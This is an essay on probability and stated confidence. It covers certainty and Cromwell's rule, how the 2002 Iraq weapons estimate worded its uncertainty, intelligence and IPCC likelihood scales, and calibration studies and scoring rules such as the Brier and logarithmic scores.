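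The table shows that nobody can go from doubt to certainty by learning more, but it doesn't show that 0 and 1 aren't probabilities. The standard axioms of probability need both numbers, and they give the whole set of possibilities a probability of 1. Yudkowsky objects that a die might land on its edge, so even "it will land on a number from 1 to 6" isn't certain. That is true, but "it will land on a number from 1 to 6, or it won't" covers the edge and everything else. He admits that if that sentence didn't have a probability of 1, mathematicians would have to prove many of their theorems again.

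When a quantity is continuous, an event with probability 0 can happen. A fair pointer, when spun, is equally likely to stop at any exact angle, specified to infinitely many decimal places. If each angle had a probability above zero, even one in a trillion, then two trillion of them would have a total probability of 2, but a total probability can't exceed 1. So each exact angle must have probability 0, even though the pointer will stop at one of them.

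Some philosophers have tried to avoid this with infinitesimals, numbers above zero but smaller than every ordinary fraction. In 2007 Timothy Williamson replied with the example of a fair coin tossed forever. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads. For that to happen, the first toss must land heads, which has a probability of 1/2, and so must all the later ones. But the later tosses are also an endless series, so the probability that they all land heads should be x too. Then x = x/2, so x = 0. Alan Hájek has argued more broadly that one can always describe a set of possibilities too large for a given supply of infinitesimals, however rich.

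Their examples refute the rule that everything possible must have a probability above zero, but they give little support to someone who assigns zero to "the collider will destroy the Earth". Nobody has to learn that the pointer stopped at one exact angle, because instruments report a small range, and ranges have probabilities above zero. (The zero that some priors give to universal laws, as with the swans, is a more disputable case.) A collider disaster isn't one point on a continuous scale, and physicists can describe observations that ought to worry them, so Cromwell's rule is sound advice for such claims.

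People can take the advice too far. For example, anyone who follows a short proof can be more than 99.99% sure that 53 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a prime factor no bigger than its square root, which is less than 8. So only 2, 3, 5 and 7 need checking, and none of them divides 53.

A popular objection to claiming 99.99% confidence is that it implies one could make 10,000 such statements and get only about one wrong. People who tried would surely do worse, because they would get tired and eventually call 51 prime (it is 3 × 17). But those mistakes would come from statements they had checked less carefully. If 10,000 statements really are as well supported as "53 is prime", we should expect about one error or fewer, whether or not any one person could produce the list.

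### "But there's still a chance, right?"

People who learn that they can't be 100% sure of anything often start saying "99%" instead. Being only 99% sure that a collider is safe would be terrifying, because a 1% chance of destroying the Earth amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Even 0.1% is a lot for a risk taken often, since a person who took a 0.1% risk of death every day would live less than three years on average.

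Others hear "not zero" and treat the possibility as open. In Read the Sequences' *But There's Still a Chance, Right?*, Yudkowsky describes telling a man who didn't believe in evolution how much DNA humans share with chimpanzees. The man suggested that it might be a coincidence. Yudkowsky said the odds against that were something like two to the power of 750 million to one, and the man replied, "But there's still a chance, right?"

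Yudkowsky admits that he no longer knows where he got the number, and that people who calculate odds like that are wrong far more often than the odds suggest. Ord makes the same point. But it doesn't justify the man's dismissal of the argument, because he hadn't found a flaw. Even if the calculation were off by millions of orders of magnitude, coincidence would still be a hopeless explanation. He was ignoring the argument because it wasn't a proof, and anyone willing to dismiss such extreme odds could dismiss any evidence.

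The same move can turn up in arguments about safety. If tiny chances of catastrophe count, can't anyone block anything by describing a big enough catastrophe? *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) reports that writers on existential risk call this problem "Pascal's mugging". (Its own subject is AI, where it says the problem doesn't arise, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.)

Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but nobody knows of any way that it could, so the world seems just as likely to end if one holds on to the pencil, and the two risks cancel out. People could at least describe a way that RHIC or the LHC might destroy the world, which is why a safety review made sense for the colliders but would be silly for the pencil.

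A plain "no" is better when the remaining chance is too small to affect what the listener does. If a visitor to CERN asks whether the LHC will destroy the Earth, the right answer is "no". "Probably not" would be badly misleading, and "one in ten million" would suggest that somebody had measured the risk. Russell's rule about uncertainty also fits here, since he ignored small doubts in everyday life but insisted on them when somebody might be burned.

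The people who decide whether to switch a collider on need a fuller answer than Marburger's "no chance" or the phrase "no danger of whatever kind", which contain nothing they can check. Giddings and Mangano listed what would have to go wrong. Gravity would have to be strong enough at short distances for the LHC to make black holes, and the black holes would have to lose their charge without evaporating. They would also have to grow fast enough to threaten the Earth, yet leave white dwarfs intact.

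## "Iraq has weapons of mass destruction": putting uncertainty into words

In October 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on authorising a war, the American intelligence agencies told it that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons." They didn't add "probably". After the invasion in March 2003, searchers found no usable stocks of either. Like the physicists who wrote the collider safety reports, the agencies were writing for people who had to make a decision and needed to know how good the evidence was.

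The term "weapons of mass destruction" covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A single find is enough to prove the claim that Iraq has some, but not a claim that something doesn't exist.

### The October 2002 estimate

The sentence comes from a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of paper that the agencies write together. They finished this one in under three weeks, largely by reusing earlier papers. *Key Judgments* (2003), by the Republican congressman Peter King, reprints the parts that the White House declassified after the invasion. The table compares some of the estimate's claims with the evidence behind them.

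| Claim | Wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical and biological weapons | Flat | Weapons from before 1991, gaps in the records of their destruction, purchases that also had civilian uses |
| It has 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents | "Probably" at least 100, "possibly" 500 | "Little specific information", as the agencies admitted |
| It has mobile factories for biological agents | Flat | Mostly one informant, whom American intelligence had never dealt with directly |
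| It is rebuilding its nuclear programme | "In the view of most agencies" | Purchases of metal tubes, magnets and machine tools, all with other uses |

Most of what the analysts knew directly about these weapons dated from before the 1991 Gulf War. They knew that Iraq had made chemical and biological weapons, had lied to UN inspectors about them, and couldn't show that it had destroyed them all. This was a good reason to suspect that Iraq had kept some, but the agencies presented the suspicion as fact.

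Some of the evidence was also weaker than it looked. The analysts argued that Iraq wouldn't buy equipment secretly for innocent purposes. But Iraq also used front companies to buy plainly civilian goods, because that was quicker than asking the UN and let managers take a cut more easily. If Iraq would have bought the equipment secretly whatever it was for, the secrecy has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is hardly evidence of weapons.

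The agencies admitted to gaps in their knowledge but treated them as a reason to expect more weapons. They judged that they were seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts, because Iraq was hiding the rest. They had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and didn't want to repeat the mistake. But they didn't warn their readers that, with so little information, they could also be overestimating.

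Some officials disagreed in the text itself. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence was inadequate to show a coherent effort to build a nuclear weapon, though it said there might be one. It thought the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets. The Energy Department's experts also doubted that the tubes were for enriching uranium, but the department still believed Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

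At the end, the agencies listed how confident they were in some of their judgments. One item under "high confidence" was that Iraq possessed banned "chemical and biological weapons and missiles". A reader couldn't tell whether the agencies were equally sure of all three. The part about missiles was right, since UN experts later found that one type could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. Under "low confidence" the agencies put "when Saddam would use weapons of mass destruction", which isn't a claim that anyone could be more or less confident in.

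Congress and the public also got an unclassified version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The classified text begins "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, and the public version omits "We judge that". The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* later underlined the words and sentences that the public version had left out. The sentence about chemical and biological weapons had no hedge in either version, so the editing can't explain why it was missing.

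Flat wording was normal in national intelligence estimates. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, counted the words used to express probability in the key judgments of estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. "Will" was by far the most common, with over 700 uses.

### What the inspectors didn't find

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, their head, Hans Blix (2003), reported more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, all without notice. His teams had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. But Iraq still hadn't accounted for many old weapons, including about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix warned the Council not to "jump to the conclusion that they exist", but said they might.

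Missing records are weak evidence of hidden weapons. Iraq said it had destroyed much of its stock in the summer of 1991 without inspectors present. If it had, the records might well be incomplete, just as they would be if Iraq had hidden the weapons.

On 7 March, Mohamed ElBaradei of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, according to a summary of his speech by the United Nations (2003). He also had evidence that the tubes were for rockets rather than a nuclear programme, because Iraq had handed over design papers, purchase records and minutes of meetings about the rockets. Documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger were not authentic.

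American officials weren't persuaded. CIA analysts suggested that Iraq was fooling the IAEA about the tubes, and blamed other null results on the inspectors' inexperience. Secretary of State Colin Powell replied to ElBaradei that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from concluding that Iraq had no nuclear programme, and soon learned that it had one.

Powell's reply was a fair argument that inspectors were likely to miss hidden weapons, but even a poor search that finds nothing should lower confidence a little. Suppose an official was 90% sure that Iraq had banned weapons. If the inspectors had a 50% chance of finding them, finding none should have lowered the official's confidence to about 82%. With an 80% chance, it should have fallen to 64%, and with a 10% chance, to 89%. An official who stayed at 90% was treating the inspections as worthless. One who became more confident, taking the lack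 of finds as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding its weapons, would have repeated Earl Warren's mistake about sabotage.

The inspections also tested the evidence that had made officials so confident. Blix said that intelligence had led his teams to documents on uranium enrichment in a private home, but in other cases to sites with no banned items. When a tip turns out to be wrong, other tips from the same source become less credible.

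Some officials were addressing whether Iraq had proved that it had disarmed, rather than whether it had weapons. In the White House's *Press Briefing Excerpts* (2003), spokesman Ari Fleischer sums up Blix's report as showing that the world had "no confidence that Saddam Hussein has disarmed". Someone could lack that confidence and still think it 50% likely that he had disarmed. The Security Council had required Iraq to prove that it had disarmed, so Iraq could break the resolution without having any weapons.

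### Rumsfeld and the absence of evidence

The US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" in 2002, before inspectors had returned to Iraq, though people often quote him as if he were explaining why they found no weapons of mass destruction. In CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), from 12 February, a journalist mentioned reports that there was no evidence that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with such weapons, and asked whether there was any. Rumsfeld answered with his remarks about "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". When another journalist complained that this was no answer, he said he could have used the line about absence of evidence, "or vice versa". He did not say whether he knew of any such evidence.

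Rumsfeld explained himself better in June, at NATO headquarters. According to the US Department of Defense's *Defense Secretary Rumsfeld Press Conference, June 6* (2002), he had looked into how long intelligence services took to learn of important events in other countries, and found that it sometimes took two years and sometimes as many as 13. If that is right, a lack of reports about a recent weapons programme is very weak evidence that there isn't one, and he was right to warn against relying on it.

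But a lack of reports can't justify raising a credence either. At the same press conference, Rumsfeld said that Iraq "without question" had a biological weapons programme. If important events can stay hidden for 13 years, one of them might be a government getting rid of its weapons, and Iraq had got rid of most of its weapons 11 years earlier.

### Was it a bad estimate or bad luck?

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and ended its nuclear programme the same year. It also found a few abandoned chemical shells from before the Gulf War. Those shells make "Iraq has chemical weapons" true on the most literal reading, but the agencies had described at least 100 tonnes of chemical agents, much of it added in the previous year. Using the shells to defend their sentence would be a motte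 and bailey.

The WMD Commission (2005), which President Bush had appointed, reported that US intelligence agencies were "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It found that the agencies believed what they wrote, and it saw no sign that they had distorted the evidence.

One wrong claim doesn't show that the agencies were badly calibrated. Many judgments in one paper were false, but most of them depended on the same false assumption, that Iraq was still building weapons and hiding them. These errors are therefore much weaker evidence of bad calibration than the same number of independent errors would be.

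One of the judgments can't be scored. The agencies wrote that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade "if left unchecked", and the invasion prevented that condition from being met.

The better criticism is that the wording went beyond the evidence, which a reader could have pointed out in October 2002. The commission made this criticism too. It said one of the main causes of the failure was that the agencies had not made clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions.

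Given Iraq's record, it seems defensible to have put the probability that it had some usable chemical or biological weapons at around 75%, with a lower probability for new production and a lower one still for a serious nuclear programme. No one can work out the exact number, and other people could defend 60% or 85%, but the evidence does not seem to have supported saying without qualification that Iraq "has" such weapons.

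An estimate of 75% would have strengthened the case for waiting, though it might not have stopped the war, since some people would have favoured invading at much lower odds. On 7 March, Blix said the remaining work would take months, not years. Someone who was 75% sure that the weapons existed could have learned a lot from a few more months of inspections, while someone who was already certain could have learned nothing important from them.

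### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

American intelligence officers had known about this problem for half a century. Sherman Kent describes discovering it in his 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability*. In March 1951 his office issued an estimate on whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia. It concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

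A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had all agreed to the sentence when they approved the estimate, what odds they had meant. One had meant 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest somewhere in between.

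No invasion came in 1951. That doesn't show that Kent's 65% was too high, and the phrase was so vague that no outcome could have counted against it.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, then tried to assign a number to each word. They started with 11 words, which was too many for the quality of their evidence, and ended with five. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. They kept "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate. They banned adjectives in front of it to get rid of phrases like "serious possibility".

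Kent called the colleagues who resisted fixed definitions "poets". They thought that a writer on such uncertain subjects could convey only a general impression, and that the definitions gave a false precision. Kent admitted that their best argument was that many readers are poets too. Even if a writer carefully chooses "probable" to mean 75%, the reader will interpret it as they usually do. Kent had no good answer and gave up on printing the table in every estimate.

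By his definitions, "we believe" and "we estimate" meant the same as "probably", and "we judge" was coming to mean the same. Dropping "we judge" from the public paper on Iraq would then have raised the stated probability by about 25 percentage points. But probably few readers of the classified version understood the phrase that way.

The definitions also show that some of the more alarming sentences of 2002 committed the agencies to little. The agencies wrote that Iraq's drones "could threaten" the United States if someone brought them close enough. Kent had listed "could" as a synonym for "possible" and noted that writers also used it to mean that a country was able to do something, but neither meaning indicates how likely the event is.

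### Two scales in use today

Something like Kent's table is now official policy. *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires American analysts to use fixed terms for likelihood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, has its own scale.

| Kent, 1964 | US intelligence | IPCC |
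|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
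| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

(The IPCC also has some extra terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100%.)

American intelligence analysts call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while climate scientists using the IPCC's scale call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's probability bands overlap, unlike the American ones, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". The American scale runs from 1% to 99%, in keeping with Cromwell's rule.

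Both organisations separate likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability that a claim is true, and confidence is how good the evidence for that probability is. The IPCC bases its confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", on the quality of the evidence and how much experts and studies agree.

By stating low confidence in a probability, a writer warns the reader that a little more evidence could change it a lot. Suppose you have tossed one coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads, while another coin is bent and has never been tossed. You might give 50% to heads on the next toss of either coin, but with less confidence for the bent one. If each then lands heads ten times in a row, by Laplace's rule your credence in another head should rise to about 92% for the bent coin but stay at about 50% for the other.

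In 2002 the agencies wrote that the chances were "even" that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme. A reader couldn't tell whether they had good evidence on both sides or no idea.

Likelihood and confidence can't be separated completely. It would be odd to call something "almost certain" while having low confidence in the evidence, because poor evidence rarely justifies a probability of 95%. People also use "high confidence" to mean "very probable". That is the natural reading in the Iraq estimate, where the agencies never defined the term. The American directive now forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusing statements such as "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely".

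In *Looking at the Fine Print*, a blog post about a later estimate on Iran, Wheaton stresses the need for a shared vocabulary. But a vocabulary is shared only if readers learn it too, which raises the poets' objection again.

### How readers take the words

Experiments suggest that the poets were largely right about readers. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published in Kent's journal alongside his article, found general agreement among intelligence staff on the meaning of "probable" and its close equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

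In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave 223 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. People's answers were usually closer to 50% than the official definitions, even when they had the IPCC's table of definitions to consult. For example, they tended to put "very likely" well below 90%.

Printing the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers' answers closer to what the IPCC meant. Budescu and colleagues later repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same pattern. Even if these readers were only copying down a number they had just seen, they were doing what the IPCC wants, which the table at the front of the report hadn't achieved.

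Officials sometimes avoid numbers and ranges because they expect to lose the public's trust if they admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and global warming. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others read a sentence saying that the figure might be somewhat higher or lower. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly. It fell mostly when the uncertainty was in words, while a numerical range reduced it little or not at all.

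This is encouraging, but it doesn't quite cover the Iraq case. Giving unemployment as a range of 3.7% to 4.1% is different from admitting a one in four chance that the weapons don't exist. The experiments also measured trust immediately, in a single sitting, so they couldn't measure later losses. A source that leaves out its uncertainty may lose far more trust when it turns out to be wrong.

### "There is no evidence"

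The phrase "there is no evidence that" can mean that people looked and found nothing, or that nobody has looked, as with the person in the snowy cabin who never checked for bear tracks.

Both inspectors used words like these on 7 March 2003. When ElBaradei said he had no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, he was drawing on 218 inspections, as well as laboratory samples and interviews with scientists. A nuclear weapons programme needs large factories, and he had found most of Iraq's industry decaying. Blix said he had found no evidence to support reports that Iraq was moving weapons by road and making biological agents in vehicles, but he also said he needed more staff to monitor road traffic. ElBaradei's search had a fair chance of finding a nuclear programme if there was one, but the search for the vehicles had hardly begun.

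The same thing happened in April 2020, when the World Health Organization said there was no evidence that people who had recovered from COVID-19 and had antibodies were protected from catching it again. Many readers took this to mean that recovery gave no protection. But the disease was too new for anyone to have found out, and the organisation soon explained that it expected some protection.

Sometimes "no evidence" has a third meaning, that some evidence exists but the speaker finds it unconvincing. The State Department's bureau made this position clear by writing of "lacking persuasive evidence" for a coherent nuclear programme. Without the word "persuasive", a reader might have thought that nobody had reported any suspicious purchases.

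A writer can avoid the ambiguity by saying who looked, where, and how likely they were to find what they were looking for. If nobody looked, it is better to say "we don't know yet".

### Stating a credence

Besides a probability for "Iraq has weapons of mass destruction", readers need to know what the number refers to and where it comes from. The table uses illustrative figures to show what the agencies might have written in October 2002.

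| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Domain | Usable chemical or biological weapons anywhere in Iraq, not counting abandoned shells from before 1991 |
| Time | 1 October 2002 |
| Number or range | Likely: about 75%, and between 60% and 85% depending on how one weighs the evidence |
| Main evidence | Iraq had such weapons before 1991, lied about them and can't show that it destroyed them all. We have no reliable recent sighting. |
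| What would change it | Finding a stockpile would settle it. If inspectors make surprise visits to the sites we suspect most and find nothing, we will go below 50%. |

Writing down in advance what would change the number makes it harder to explain away a null result. The promise to go below 50% is based on about a 70% chance that such visits would find the weapons if they existed. Finding nothing would then lower the estimate from 75% to 47%. An analyst who thinks the chance is only 20% should say so before the inspectors set out, and promise a smaller change. Under the American directive, analysts should similarly name, where appropriate, the signs that would change their judgments.

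In conversation, a couple of sentences are enough. Nora, who told Sam that there are no aliens in the galaxy, could have said, "I'm about 95% sure there are no other civilisations in the Milky Way now, mainly because nobody seems to have settled it. If travel between stars turned out to be impossible, I'd drop to about 50%."

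## Sure and wrong: scoring stated probabilities

Nora says she is 95% sure that there are no other civilisations in the galaxy, but people who say they are 95% sure aren't always right 95% of the time. To test this kind of confidence, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein used questions with known answers. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), they asked people general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and had them say how likely their answers were to be right. When people said they were 100% certain, they were wrong roughly one time in five.

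A scale that stops at 100% leaves very confident people little room to show how confident they are, so in later experiments Fischhoff and his colleagues asked for odds instead. One task was to say which of two causes of death killed more Americans. On this task, people who gave odds of 100 to 1 that they were right were right about 73% of the time, rather than the 99% those odds imply. At 1,000 to 1 they were right roughly 80% to 90% of the time, and at a million to one roughly 90% to 95%. Many gave odds above 50 to 1 that murder killed more people than suicide, when suicide killed more. People remained overconfident even after careful instruction in what odds mean.

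To test whether people took the numbers seriously, the researchers offered some of them a game. For every answer to which a player had given odds of at least 50 to 1, the experimenter would draw a chip from a bag of 100 chips, two of them red. The player would win a dollar for each red chip and lose a dollar for each wrong answer. Players could expect to make money only if they got fewer than 2% of these answers wrong. Most people agreed to play, and at their actual error rates they could expect to lose money.

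Trivia tests may make people look worse calibrated than they are, because psychologists can pick questions with surprising answers, and the players had no practice or feedback. A better test would use important questions that weren't written to trick people, and would give them regular feedback.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, began a forecasting tournament between five university-based teams. One team, the Good Judgment Project, did so well that after two years IARPA stopped funding the other four. Its forecasters were volunteers, mostly well educated, who received a few hundred dollars a year regardless of their accuracy. They answered questions such as whether a particular cardinal would be the next pope, and could change their forecasts until a question closed.

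Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 of these people on 344 questions. On average they were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time, a gap of about two percentage points. Earlier studies had found an average gap of about nine points, so this result is impressive, especially as IARPA had chosen hard questions.

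The project also randomly assigned its forecasters to work alone or in online teams, with or without an hour of training in probability. Overconfidence was 4.3 points among untrained people working alone and 0.7 points among trained people in teams. The benefit of training lasted all year. Forecasters who rated themselves as experts on a question were no more accurate than the rest, and hardly any better calibrated.

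The forecasters did worst when they claimed certainty. Forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time, but forecasts of 100% came true only 84% of the time. Forecasts of 100% were less accurate when made early. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that those made in the first fifth of a question's life were right about 70% of the time, and those made in the last fifth about 90%. People had claimed certainty early on and not revised their forecasts.

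After the first year the project took the best 2% of its forecasters, called them "superforecasters", and put them in teams together. If they had merely been lucky, their results should have slipped back towards the average in the second year. They didn't, and the superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question when members of ordinary teams made 1.6. (Moore and colleagues left them out, so the 84% isn't flattered by their results.)

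### Officials, experts and AI forecasters

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports on surveys of 1,894 military and civilian officials, from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who judge uncertain claims for a living. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true less than 60% of the time. When they gave 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. When they used words instead of numbers, 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

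These were quick answers to a questionnaire, and officials presumably take more care over a real decision. But their overconfidence was easy to reduce. Some of them spent about two minutes reading about earlier groups' overconfidence before they answered, and their answers were more cautious and more accurate than the others'.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried a longer time span. In 2022 it asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, along with many smaller questions that would resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both expected too much progress in green technology and too little in AI. Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that current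 trends would continue.

AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025, and the remaining gap could easily be luck. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using another benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new AI models with human forecasts from 2024. The objection is fair, though it comes from a company that sells human forecasts, and it doesn't affect Wilson's comparison. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks the open question is how far this success carries over to less traditional questions.

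### The Brier score

Tournaments need a rule for grading a forecast once the answer is known. The usual one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

(f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. (Mellers and colleagues also add the squared error for the opposite outcome, which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question.)

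Squaring the error looks arbitrary, but it gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster's true credence is p and she states f. She expects to score (1 − f)² with probability p, and f² with probability 1 − p, so her expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

Multiplying this out gives f² − 2pf + p, which is the same as

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her choice of f doesn't affect the second term. The first term is zero when f = p and positive otherwise, so she gets the best expected score by stating her true credence. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

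Some sensible-looking rules are improper. If the penalty were the distance between f and o, a forecaster with a credence of 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70%, but only 0.30 for saying 100%. That rule would reward absolute claims. Under the Brier score, she would expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

A forecaster's score on a single question is weak evidence of skill. For one question in the first year of the tournament, forecasters estimated the probability of a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the months passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone, though they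 did much better over the whole year.

### The logarithmic score

Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The two rules differ most when something happens that the forecaster had almost ruled out.

| Forecast for an event that happens | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.7 |
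| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

If the event happens, a forecaster who said 0% does barely worse under the Brier score than one who said 1%. The logarithmic score gives the 0% forecast an infinite penalty, so no later success can make up for it, just as no evidence can raise a credence of zero.

When an event happens, the gap between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the natural logarithm of their likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the event favours one forecast over the other. If one forecaster gave the event 10% and the other gave it 1%, the ratio is 10 and the gap is 2.3. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. The Brier scores for those two forecasts, 0.95 and 0.84, look similar,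 but the experts had given the result nearly four times the probability.

The difference matters most for claims like the ones about the collider. Suppose a physicist privately thinks that the chance of a disaster is one in 1,000 but tells the public it is one in a billion. By the derivation above, her expected Brier penalty for misreporting is (f − p)², or about 0.000001, so the Brier score gives people almost no incentive to report small risks honestly. The expected logarithmic penalty is about 0.013, which is still small but more than 10,000 times as large.

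On the other hand, one careless 0% for an event that then happens brings an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no number of excellent forecasts on other questions can offset. This is too harsh for a tournament with thousands of volunteers, and the Brier score is a reasonable choice there. Mellers and colleagues say their main results were the same under either rule.

A flat claim doesn't include a probability to score. If someone says "there are no aliens in the galaxy" and one is found, the logarithmic penalty is infinite if the claim is read as 100% certain, but 3.0 if it is charitably read as 95%. The score depends almost entirely on the reading, so it is only fair to agree on one with the speaker before the answer is known.

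### Why calibration isn't enough

Calibration is only part of what these scores measure. If it rains in a town on 40 days out of 100 and Ann forecasts a 40% chance of rain every morning, she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

Ben looks at the sky before he forecasts. On half the days he says 70%, and it rains on 35 of those 50. On the other half he says 10%, and it rains on five. He is perfectly calibrated too, but his forecasts are much more useful. Cal sees the same sky as Ben but doesn't believe in percentages. When Ben says 70%, Cal says "it will rain", by which he means 100%. When Ben says 10%, Cal says "it won't", by which he means 0%.

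The American meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score so that these differences become visible:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calculating the parts starts with grouping the days that had the same forecast. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and how often it rained in that group. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often it rained in each group and how often it rained overall, so it measures how well the forecaster tells wet days from dry ones. Both averages weight each group by its number of days. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, the overall share of rainy days. It depends on the weather, so it is the same for every forecaster.

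| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Cal | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Cal makes nothing but absolute claims, and 20 of his 100 are false, yet he beats Ann. He knows something about the weather and she doesn't. His habit of speaking flatly throws away more than half the advantage that this knowledge gives Ben. (Under the logarithmic score he would come last, with an infinite penalty.)

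The NATO officials were like a more extreme Cal. They could tell which statements were more likely to be true, so they had some resolution. But their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything, because their overconfidence hurt their score more than their resolution helped it. Among the Good Judgment forecasters, training and teamwork improved both calibration and resolution, and the superforecasters' lead came largely from resolution.

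### A hundred claims at 99.9%

Suppose a scientist makes 100 independent claims, each with 99.9% confidence, and all of them turn out true. If her real error rate is the 0.1% her confidence implies, the chance of making no errors is 0.999^100, or 90%. If it is 0.5%, the chance is still 61%. Her record therefore favours 0.1% over 0.5% by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5.

We would learn a little more if she made one or more mistakes, since the chance of that is 10% at her stated error rate and 39% at the higher one. But that is a ratio of only about four to one, and someone who already trusted her could reasonably put a single mistake down to bad luck.

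By the rule of three, she would need to make about 3,000 claims without a mistake to bring the 95% upper limit on her error rate down to 0.1%. To bring it down to one in a million, she would need three million, which would take more than 800 years at ten claims a day.

The Good Judgment Project's results aren't much help here either. IARPA tried to avoid questions whose answer already looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely, so the project showed good calibration mostly on harder questions than "Will the collider destroy the Earth?"

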